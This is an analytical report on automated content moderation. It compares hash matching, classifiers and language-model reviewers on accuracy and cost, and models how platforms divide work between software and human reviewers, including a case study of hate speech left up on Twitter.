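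In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual copyright claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Manual claims may be disputed more often because people search for the harder cases that software has missed.

### What matching misses

Hash matching cannot recognise a new image, however obviously illegal it is. Generative AI worsens this problem because offenders can produce new images faster than analysts can find and confirm them. Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to the European Commission, though these include uses of AI other than making images. Matching can still help investigators find new material by leading them to an offender who has it.

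A database can also be too narrow. Ofcom notes that UK law covers some drawings and computer-generated images, as well as indecent images of children that show no sexual activity. A platform that uses only hashes of material that is illegal under a narrower foreign definition will miss some images that are illegal in the UK.

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, prevents matching on the platform's servers. The reports concerning the EU that NCMEC received from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes a global fall in reports partly to encryption, so the drop is not evidence of less abuse. The law can also restrict scanning. The EU's temporary rule that let messaging services voluntarily scan for abuse images expired on 3 April 2026 without a replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns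 urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

Determined offenders can try to alter images enough to avoid a match. Researchers have shown that perceptual hashes are vulnerable to deliberate attacks, but Levy and Robinson wrote in 2022 that they knew of no real-world attack in more than a decade of widespread use. Matching probably works best against people who share old material without trying hard to hide it.

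### Why it is the first tool regulators ask for

Most of the expensive human judgment happens once, when an analyst confirms that the original image is illegal. Every platform that uses the database can then apply that decision to any number of uploads, and each check costs little more than computing a hash and looking it up. PDQ is open source, and the European Commission describes PhotoDNA as free of charge under a licence that limits it to detecting child sexual abuse. A matching system that Microsoft announced in 2023 made searches about 350 times faster.

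Platforms still pay to build and maintain the system and to review matches, and Ofcom includes all of these in its cost estimates. Copyright matching can cost far more, partly because the platform has to manage ownership claims and payments. YouTube says it has invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in its copyright tools.

Hash matching is also easier to require by law than software that judges new material, because a regulator can point to a specific confirmed image and ask why the platform let it through again. It usually produces fewer errors, too. Google's reviewers rejected about one in 180 hash matches in 2024, while moderators at the social app Yubo took no action on 13% of cases that software had flagged as grooming. Ofcom's first codes under the UK's Online Safety Act called for hash matching against CSAM, and Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until 30 September 2026 to adopt it for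 intimate images or show that they had something equally effective.

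## Classifiers and language models that judge new material

Platforms need software that can apply a rule to posts that hash matching can't recognise and no reviewer has seen. A classifier learns the rule from examples that reviewers have labelled, while a language-model reviewer, which is a large language model, reads the rule in a written policy along with the post. This difference affects the price of each decision, the mistakes the software makes and the work it takes to change a rule.

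### How a classifier learns a rule

Building a classifier takes five steps:

1. The platform turns its policy into detailed labelling guidelines.
2. Reviewers apply the guidelines to thousands of example posts and label each one as a violation or not.
3. Training software adjusts the classifier until it gives high scores to posts labelled as violations and low scores to the rest.
4. The platform tests the classifier on labelled posts that it kept out of the training.
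5. The platform picks a threshold.

Here is a toy classifier. It starts every post at −4, adds 3 if the post contains the word "vermin" and adds 2 if it names a religious group. A formula then turns the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A post that calls a religious group vermin has a total of 1 and a score of 0.73, while a post that only names the group has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12.

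The software finds the numbers −4, 3 and 2 by training on labelled examples. For each example, it calculates a penalty of −ln(score) if reviewers labelled the post a violation and −ln(1 − score) if they labelled it permitted. At a score of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 for a violation and 1.31 for a permitted post. The software then repeatedly makes small changes to the three numbers to lower the average penalty.

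The toy classifier also gives 0.73 to a post that condemns someone for calling the group vermin. Real classifiers can have millions of adjustable numbers and take word order into account, so they can learn to distinguish some of these posts from attacks on the group, but only if the labelled examples include enough such condemnations.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that the social network Bluesky uses. A commercial classifier called Hive gives each image 128 scores, and Bluesky's software compares some of them with fixed thresholds. The software labels an image as pornography if its score for sexual activity is at least 0.90, and as self-harm if its score for self-harm is at least 0.96. Bluesky can make a rule stricter by lowering its threshold, but it cannot use thresholds to enforce a distinction that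 none of the scores measures.

That kind of change requires new labels. Suppose a platform starts allowing crude insults, but only against politicians. Training examples that contain such insults would now have the wrong label, so reviewers would have to find and relabel them before the platform could retrain and retest the classifier. At the earlier rate of 60 to 80 cents for three reviews of a post, reviewing 100,000 examples would cost $60,000 to $80,000 in US wages. Huang adds that a classifier trained on one set of posts rarely does as well on posts from another culture, language or context, so a platform may need new labels even when its rules stay the same.

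### Giving the policy to a language model

A language-model reviewer works from a prompt. In their prompt, Majumdar and colleagues told the model that it was a content moderator, set out Bluesky's policy, added the post's text and images, and asked for the best-fitting label and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The model needs no labelled examples of the rule because it has learned general patterns of language from a huge collection of text.

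A language model can also produce a score, as a classifier does. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked if a post breaks the policy. The score is between 0 and 1, and a platform can apply a threshold to it.

A platform that moderates with a language model changes a rule by editing the prompt. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that Dave Willner, who has worked on trust and safety policy for OpenAI, believes this approach offers better accuracy, faster changes at scale and explanations for users. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells such models, but the advantage in changing rules follows from having them in the prompt.

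*Case as Judge* (2026) warns, however, that small changes to the wording or layout of the policy in a prompt can alter decisions on posts that the change wasn't about. A careful platform would therefore retest the prompt on a set of labelled posts after every edit. It would still have to label those test posts, even though using a language model spares it from labelling a training set.

A platform can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on reviewers' past decisions. The model can learn reviewers' practices that the written policy leaves out, but it becomes tied to the rules those decisions followed. A more flexible alternative is to keep a library of past decisions and show the model the ones most similar to each new post. *Case as Judge* proposes such a library, in which the platform changes a rule by relabeling stored cases.

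| Design | Source of the rule | Work needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labelled examples | Relabel, retrain, test |
| Language model with a written policy | Text in the prompt | Edit the text, test |
| Fine-tuned language model | Past decisions, often with policy text | Relabel, retrain, test |
| Language model with a case library | Stored decisions | Relabel stored cases, test |

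### The Zefr study

The most detailed comparison of price and accuracy comes from Zefr, which sells brand-safety services that help advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares six models with the company's professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 videos for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About 55% of the videos (823) were positive, meaning they belonged to the category being tested.

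Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. The models got the same portion, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. The Gemini models received the video itself, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames. The researchers broke each category into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and counted a video as positive if the model answered yes to any of them.

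| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

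The best models cost 3% to 6% as much as the reviewers. GPT-4o cost 17 times as much as its "mini" version and scored slightly lower. It also did worse in one category than its average score suggests, finding only 64% of the videos showing death, injury or conflict, compared with 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pictures seem to matter most in this category, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score rose from 0.79 with text alone to 0.91 when it also had the video.

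The reviewers' lead over the models is probably smaller than it looks. The models were scored against the reviewers' own labels, while a senior reviewer scored the reviewers by checking a sample of their decisions. Someone checking a colleague's answer is likely to agree with it more often than someone judging the video from scratch. In one case, every model correctly put a video about a fictional serial killer in the death category, and the senior reviewer corrected the person who had left it out.

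These results also may not apply directly to content moderation in 2026. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zefr has a commercial interest in the subject. A third of the test was about recognising children's videos, which break no rules.

### From a test set to ordinary traffic

More than half of the videos in Zefr's test were positive, a far higher share than a platform would find in normal traffic. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's precision and recall imply about 782 true positives and 117 false positives. With 677 negative videos, the false positive rate was about 17%.

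If only 1% of a platform's videos broke the rule, the same recall and false positive rate would give:

precision = 0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.173) ≈ 5%

Out of a million videos, the model would flag about 9,500 violations and 171,000 permitted videos. Precision would fall by different amounts for all the models and the professional reviewers. GPT-4o had a lower F1 score than Flash-Lite in the study, but its false positive rate was only about 6%, so its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 12%, more than twice Flash-Lite's. The professional reviewers' precision would fall from 98% to about 29%.

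This calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays the same, which is probably too pessimistic. Zefr's negative videos may have been unusually hard to distinguish from the positive ones, whereas most ordinary videos have nothing to do with drugs or war. The yes-or-no method may also have raised the false positive rate. If a category had ten questions and a model independently gave a wrong yes to each one 2% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 18% of negative videos.

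### ModerationBench and newer models

ModerationBench, a test by Majumdar and colleagues, shows how much the mix of posts matters. It contains four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. Two of the researchers independently judged every post using Bluesky's label definitions and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). A third settled the remaining disagreements.

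The table gives results for two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and for Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. The prompts for all three included Bluesky's full policy.

| Posts | Share unsafe | Gemini 3.5 F1 | GPT-5.6 F1 | Gemma 4 F1 | Bluesky's own system F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
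| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Verified organisations | 0% | – | – | – | – |

Gemini's false positive rate varied widely between sets of posts. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the permitted posts among those Bluesky had labelled, 12% in the similar set and 1.5% in the random sample. It flagged none of the posts from verified organisations. The 17% rate in Zefr's test is therefore a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Even with a rate of 1.5%, however, only 55% of the posts Gemini flagged in the random sample were unsafe.

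The random sample is the only fair comparison with Bluesky's own system, because Bluesky's past decisions determined which posts went into the two harmful-looking sets. Of the roughly 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, Bluesky caught about three, with no false positives, and Gemini caught 16 to 18. With so few unsafe posts, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall of 67% is wide, from roughly 48% to 81%. Bluesky may have chosen its high thresholds to avoid wrongly labelling posts.

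When the models had only short definitions of the labels, they flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. For Gemini, examples of typical past decisions worked about as well as the detailed policy, with an F1 score of 0.59, but took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

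Gemini's built-in safety filters blocked up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled when the prompt contained the written policy, and up to 11.4% when it also contained examples of harmful posts. A platform that relies on a commercial model needs another way to judge the blocked posts, many of which are likely to be violations.

Language models are less accurate at applying the rules that Reddit communities write for themselves. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports a test that pairs a rule-breaking comment with a permitted one from the same discussion. The system has to name the broken rule or say that there isn't one. GPT-5.2 scored 54% to 58%, depending on its settings and how much of the discussion it could see, while approving every comment would score 50%. Given only the comment and the rules, its high-effort version named the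 right rule for 41% of violations and cleared 69% of permitted comments.

Giving a model similar past decisions can improve its accuracy. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that reads text but returns only a choice and numbers such as a confidence value. Adding five similar past cases raised its score on the same Reddit comments from 48% to 54%, and on a test of Facebook's 41 hate speech rules from 29% to 52%. Laya, a similar model, gained much less on both tests.

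### Speed and price per item

| Judge | Material | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, short definitions | Bluesky post | 0.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.5, short definitions | Bluesky post | 0.7 cents |
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | Bluesky post | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | Bluesky post | 1.6 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Video, up to 60 seconds | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | Video, up to 60 seconds | 28 cents |
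| US reviewer at $20 an hour | Mixed queue | 20–27 cents |
| Zefr's reviewers | Video, up to 60 seconds | 65 cents |

These are costs per item judged, calculated from the totals in the two studies and the earlier estimate of reviewers' wages. They leave out engineering, testing and the cost of mistakes. A longer policy can also raise the cost. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words, while Majumdar and colleagues counted more than 26,000 in Meta's.

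With the full policy, GPT-5.6 took an average of 1.5 to 3.2 seconds per post and Gemini 3.5 took 4.8 to 8.3 seconds, depending mainly on the number of images. A reviewer needs about 30 seconds, usually after the post has waited in a queue. Gemma 4 processed 49 posts with text and an image per minute on a machine with one graphics processor. At that rate, it would process about 70,000 a day. It would take 90 to 120 reviewers to handle that many in one shift.

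Classifiers are still faster and cheaper than language models because they do much less computation per post. Huang argues that a language model's extra delay and cost cancel much of its benefit in easy cases. At one cent per post, checking all 375 million tweets from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied would cost $3.8 million. Checking that many every day for a year would cost about $1.4 billion, more than a quarter of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

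### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar posts

Fine-tuning can produce high scores on posts that resemble the training data. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) combined ten collections of labelled posts into one benchmark and sorted the collections' 49 categories into "safe" and "unsafe". They trained a model called SafePhi on 90% of the roughly 263,000 examples and tested it on the rest. SafePhi's macro F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe posts) was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard and 0.61 for ShieldGemma.

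SafePhi lost its lead on most other datasets. On OLID, a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets, SafePhi scored 0.52, compared with 0.73 for OpenAI's tool. On another hate speech dataset, SafePhi scored 0.53, compared with 0.66 for Llama Guard.

The way the benchmark combines its sources may explain some of this. All 48,823 training examples from one collection are safe, while 98% of those from another are unsafe. A system that knew only which collection a post came from, and always chose that collection's more common label, would be right about 82% of the time on the training data. Its macro F1 score there would be 0.81, higher than the OpenAI tool's score on the test set. SafePhi may therefore have partly learned to recognise the style of each source.

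Some of the labels are also hard to defend. The benchmark counts a tweet about police firing tear gas at protesters as unsafe because the original researchers had labelled it as describing force. It does the same with a remark about having eaten yellow snow as a child. A model that allows these posts loses points, even though most platforms would probably consider that the right decision.

ModerationBench found a similar problem with models tuned for one set of rules. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, while the general-purpose Llama 4 scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Giving Llama Guard the same policy raised its score only to 0.24. Using its own rules, it also flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which were unsafe. Such models mostly check chatbot conversations, where the typical violations are quite different from those on a social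 network.

### Recurring mistakes

Many errors come from words that often appear in violations but are harmless in a particular post. In Zefr's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama classed a video called "grass dealer" as drug content, although it was about a lawn care company. The Gemini models classed adult material about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys".

Offensive but permitted speech is especially difficult to classify. Bluesky's policy allows crude language that expresses frustration or excitement and doesn't attack anyone. When ModerationBench used past decisions as guidance, the "rude" label accounted for 43% of all false positives on random posts. Across ten models, the false positive rate was 29% when models were shown the past cases most similar to each post and 14% when they were shown typical ones. A harmless post full of swearing looks a lot like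 previous violations, and past examples don't show why the new post is different.

Quotation causes the same kind of error, as the toy classifier's score for a post condemning an insult showed. Mazzoni and Failla cite tests in which hate speech detectors had trouble with counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful remarks). The surrounding conversation may show who is quoting whom, but many tests, including ModerationBench, give the model only one post.

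Moderation models often miss violations expressed through irony or coded language, which can convey hostility without slurs. In Machlovi and colleagues' data, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma passed a sarcastic tweet about being surprised that a woman could park well, which the annotators had labelled sexist. Llama Guard also passed posts demanding that immigrants be sent back.

Reclaimed slurs combine several of these difficulties, since members of a group may affectionately use a word that others use to insult them. Chance and Chang tested eight models and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay men and women. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. Agreement between the systems and the majority of annotators was low, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black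 people, where nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use in the test.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt raised the F1 scores of some models by 0.11 to 0.27 but lowered those of two others. ShieldGemma improved mainly because it gave lower scores to all the posts, including the insulting ones. The comparison is flawed because the annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a system can't usually tell from the text. The general-purpose models were also old by 2026, but better models alone may not solve the problem, because a platform's reviewers often don't know who the author is either.

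### Languages other than English

Language models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a guide from a civil society group, explains that multilingual models apply word associations and grammar learned from languages with a lot of text to those with less. This helps when a language has little training data, but the associations can be wrong. All six models in Zefr's study classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. The researchers suggest that the models had linked the word "addiction" to drugs and may have understood the context less well in Japanese.

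Levi and colleagues report that the models generally did worse on videos in languages other than English, which made up about two-thirds of the test, but give no scores by language. Their main results could therefore be too low for English and too high for some other languages. Willner also lists performance across languages and cultures as an open question.

A language model can moderate posts in a language for which a platform has few labelled examples, but a person still has to check its decisions. If 1% of Maltese posts broke a rule, Meta's one Maltese reviewer would have to read about 10,000 random posts to find 100 violations and measure the model's recall on them. At 700 posts per shift, this would take nearly three working weeks.

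### What average accuracy hides

Huang's argument against judging language models by average accuracy centers on the difference between easy cases, such as an obvious insult, and hard ones, such as a reclaimed slur. Suppose 86.5% of cases are easy and 13.5% are hard. One system is right about 99.5% of the easy cases and guesses at random on the hard ones, getting half right. Another is right about 96% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones. The first has the higher average, 92.8% to 92.5%, even though it cannot judge hard cases.

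Huang also doubts that hard cases have a correct answer. He points out that 26 of the 43 free speech cases decided by the US Supreme Court over 20 years had dissenting opinions. He thinks language models would be more useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, giving reviewers context, explaining decisions and helping users take part. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adopts much of this plan, proposing that models handle easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones.

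The share of hard cases in the example comes from a study of Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 communities and found that 13.5% belonged to cases in which moderators had taken conflicting actions. Language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones, as Huang would expect. The communities had chosen to publish their moderation logs and many were political, so the disputed share could be lower elsewhere.

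Many disputed cases in the same data do seem to have a better answer, which suggests a reply to Huang. Nearly half of the disputed actions were in cases involving a bot, and when a bot acted first, it removed the post 95% of the time. Human moderators usually restored these posts. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 more days of experience. Some disputes therefore look like ordinary mistakes by a crude filter or a newer moderator. This is a reason to keep measuring accuracy on hard cases, but separately from easy ones.

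Judging hard cases by the quality of the explanation has its own risk, because a model can give a reason that sounds closer to the policy without reading the post any better. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models used the new vocabulary to justify both kinds of decision. Words from the definition of reclaimed use even appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

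Mazzoni and Failla's results give some idea of how well software could do the sorting that Huang's plan needs. On a text version of ModerationBench, Jev was highly confident about 72% of posts and correct on 94% of those. It was correct on only 67% of the rest, so its confidence helped separate easy posts from hard ones. But about three in ten of its errors were among the confident decisions, which a platform following Huang's plan might never send to a reviewer. On the Reddit comments, Jev was highly confident about 41% of its decisions and wrong on nearly a third of those.

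## Dividing the work between machines and reviewers

Most large platforms let software settle the clear cases and pay people to judge some of the rest. A common method uses two thresholds. Software acts on posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves those below the lower one alone and sends those in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe this as existing practice. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that its software might remove a post it rated nearly certain to break the rules, and would otherwise rank the post for reviewers.

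The middle band of posts sent to human reviewers has to be narrow. Lykouris and Weng put Facebook's volume in 2023 at 60 billion posts a month, with about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer judged 700 posts every day, together they could review about one post in 190.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the machine has a probability m of deciding a case wrongly and a reviewer has a probability h. An error costs L and a review costs c. Leaving the case to the machine has an expected cost of m × L, while sending it to a reviewer costs h × L + c. The review is therefore worth paying for when:

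(m − h) × L > c

*AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to pass to human reviewers by comparing people's past answers with the correct ones. A case that is hard for the machine may not be worth passing on, because the reviewer may find it just as hard.

Here is the rule applied to two kinds of post, with invented error rates and costs:

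| | Mild insult | Death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of error (m) | 20% | 5% |
| Reviewer's chance of error (h) | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of an error (L) | $1 | $1,000 |
| Expected saving from review, (m − h) × L | $0.10 | $30 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Cheaper choice | Machine | Reviewer |

Only the threat is worth reviewing, even though the machine is four times as likely to be wrong about the insult as about the threat. To make review worthwhile, a reviewer would have to be 25 percentage points less likely to err than the machine on the insult, but only 0.025 points less likely on the threat.

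If the scores are calibrated, the platform can also use the rule to set its two thresholds. Calibrated means, for example, that 70% of the posts that score 0.7 violate the policy, so the machine would be wrong to remove such a post 30% of the time. With the reviewer error rates in the table, insults are worth reviewing only if they score between 0.35 and 0.65, while threats are worth reviewing from about 0.02 to 0.98. A platform that uses the same thresholds for both will waste reviewers' time on insults or leave too many possible threats to the machine.

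This calculation assigns the same cost to a missed violation and a wrongful removal. In practice the costs differ, and the platform may bear little of the cost of a wrongful removal. If it loses less than 25 cents when it deletes a permitted post, it never saves money by having someone check a post that the machine would remove. The user who wrote the post may lose much more, but the platform doesn't count that loss unless a law or an angry customer forces it to.

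### Which posts reviewers see first

Meta ranks its review queue partly by severity and speed of sharing, both of which make an error more harmful. VentureBeat, in *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, quoted a Facebook product manager who expected to use more automation for less severe violations, especially if they weren't spreading quickly. This matches the escalation rule.

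How the likelihood of a violation should affect a post's place in the review queue depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. If the platform leaves them up, reviewers should see the most likely violations first, because those are the posts most likely to be left up wrongly. If software removes the most likely violations automatically, reviewers are more useful on the uncertain ones.

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned minor or obviously permitted posts. Meta's software now closes some reports without a reviewer. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, it also sends posts to reviewers who know the language and subject, which makes errors less likely.

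When the number of reviewers is fixed, the platform should also consider how long each case takes. Spending 30 seconds reviewing a threat to save $30 should take priority over spending ten minutes reviewing a video to save $60.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

The hardest number to get for the escalation rule is the machine's chance of error on a particular post. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to estimate it. Their predictor uses three kinds of evidence from a language model's answer:

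- The probabilities the model gave to possible answers, including how far its first choice was ahead of the second.
- The confidence the model stated, as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high".
- Whether the model answered "inconclusive", either because it lacked evidence, such as a transcript, or because the policy didn't cover the case.

The researchers suggest sending cases marked "inconclusive" for lack of evidence to senior reviewers, and using those marked "inconclusive" because of gaps in the policy to improve the guidelines.

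They tested the predictor on 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on the 1,500 videos from an earlier comparison of models and reviewers by Zefr, where most of the researchers work. They compared the predictor with three simple measures based only on answer probabilities. For all seven models tested on the texts, the reported cost was 29% to 71% lower than with the best simple measure. On the videos, it was 41% lower for GPT-4o mini but differed by 6% or less for five of the nine models.

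These savings are too high because the cost formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error. It adds the full cost of each missed error to the total, but also subtracts that cost, minus the price of the review, for each caught error. The table below counts each error once, for GPT-4o mini's decisions on about 900 text cases. The number of errors caught is inferred from the study's F1 scores and review counts. The totals assume that reviewers are always right and that an error costs $1 and a review 64 cents, the same ratio as in the study.

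| | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 150 | $150 |
| Best simple measure | 331 | 117 | 33 | $245 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | $140 |

The trained predictor still costs 43% less than the simple measure (the reported figure was 71%), but only 7% less than having no reviewers. This is because a review that costs 64% as much as an error lowers the total cost only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 71% of the decisions the predictor escalated were wrong, just above that threshold, compared with 35% for the simple measure.

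The result depends heavily on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review, which Bachar and colleagues based partly on the business Zefr would lose when customers noticed mistakes. If an error cost more than about 15 times as much as a review, the simple measure would be cheaper because it caught 12 more errors. However, the platform could also make the predictor escalate more cases.

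The predictor needs past decisions with known answers, about 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos. A platform therefore has to pay for labels before it can save on reviews. Asking the language model to reason step by step didn't help, because it raised the model's confidence without making that confidence more accurate.

### How much hate Twitter removed

Tonneau and colleagues tested the division of labour on ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer. They sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. For each language or country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and reposts they received in their first ten minutes. Annotators labelled every tweet, and five months later the researchers checked which were still online.

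About 80% of the hateful tweets were. The table shows the results for the random samples in the eight languages.

| Type of tweet | Number in sample | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 706 | 20% |
| Hateful and violent | 60 | 20% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% |
| Scam | 147 | 56% |

Twitter removed even fewer hateful tweets than these figures suggest, because they include tweets that users deleted themselves. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. After adjustment for differences such as language and retweets, hateful tweets were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones. The difference was 17 points for adult content and 29 for scams.

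The study also found no sign that Twitter prioritized violent or popular hateful tweets. The sample of violent tweets was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, though ranking by severity and reach should make them more likely to.

Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so two managements share responsibility for the result. The researchers mainly blame the earlier one, because most removals probably happen within weeks and even openly violent tweets stayed up.

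### A poor classifier that ranks well

Better software alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers tested Perspective API, GPT-5.1 and widely used open-source classifiers, and none combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets but also flagged many permitted ones. Perspective API was the best of the classifiers in all eight languages, but its average precision, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, was 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.

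Rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

The scores were still useful for triage, because the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets included about half of the hateful ones. In a million tweets, 2,900 of them hateful, that top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting them all would mostly remove tweets that aren't hateful, since precision is only 4.5%. But a reviewer reading them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

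### Simulating the combined system

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people decide. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier gives each tweet a hatefulness score.
2. Software multiplies the score by log(1 + engagement), using engagement from the first ten minutes.
3. Reviewers start with the highest-ranked tweets. Three people read each one, at 100 tweets an hour, so each full-time position clears about 267 tweets a day.
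4. The researchers add up the engagement on the hateful tweets that reviewers reached and divide it by the engagement on all hateful tweets.

The result is their estimate of the exposure that moderation prevents. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking.

To represent current staffing, the researchers used the number of moderators X reported for each language in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. Under these assumptions, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with reported figures. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A large reduction required about 1,000 moderators for German, and a similar reduction required at least ten times as many for Arabic.

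Ranking tweets by engagement lowers the cost of review substantially. About two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all engagement. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, about half the 16.6% needed to review 80% of all hateful tweets.

### The price compared with the maximum fines

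| Language | Annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of global revenue (about $66 million) | 10% of global revenue (UK) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million, or about $52.5 million (Germany, 2022) |
| French and German | 0.8% of global revenue | 6% of global revenue (EU) |
| All eight | 7.9% of global revenue (about $400 million) | 10% (UK) or 6% (EU) |

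The English and German estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue and $8 million to $30 million. The estimates cover tweets in those languages worldwide, so they probably overstate the cost of complying with one country's law. The total for all eight languages may exceed the UK maximum, but much of it comes from Arabic and Turkish tweets, which UK and EU regulators have less reason to police.

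That total depends most on the wage assumption. The estimate uses the $20 US wage for English and the lower purchasing-power equivalents described earlier for other languages. Each position covers eight hours a day for 365 days, so an English-language position costs $58,400 a year. If Twitter paid $20 an hour for all 21,665 positions, the cost would rise from 7.9% of revenue to about 25%. English and German would need only about 1,600 of those positions, so their costs depend much less on cheap labour elsewhere.

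Tonneau and colleagues argue that the maximum fines are high enough to make moderation the rational choice, provided regulators enforce them. This condition is demanding because a company that cared only about money would compare the cost of moderation with the fine it expected to pay, not the largest possible fine. Even if moderation removed all risk of a fine, the English-language programme would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of the maximum UK fine without it were at least 13%. For the German programme, the chance of the old German fine would have to be about 40%.

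German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech in 2022, but only 16% of the hateful German-language tweets disappeared, compared with 20% across the eight languages. The researchers suggest this may be because German fines, such as the €2 million one against Facebook, had targeted reporting and procedural failures rather than the failure to remove posts.

### What the simulation leaves out

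Like the earlier costs per decision, these estimates cover only reviewers' wages. They leave out appeals and the harm from wrongful removals. The simulation covers only hate speech in text, while a real platform also has to moderate images and video and deal with many other kinds of violation. It also excludes Japanese, the second most common language on Twitter that day.

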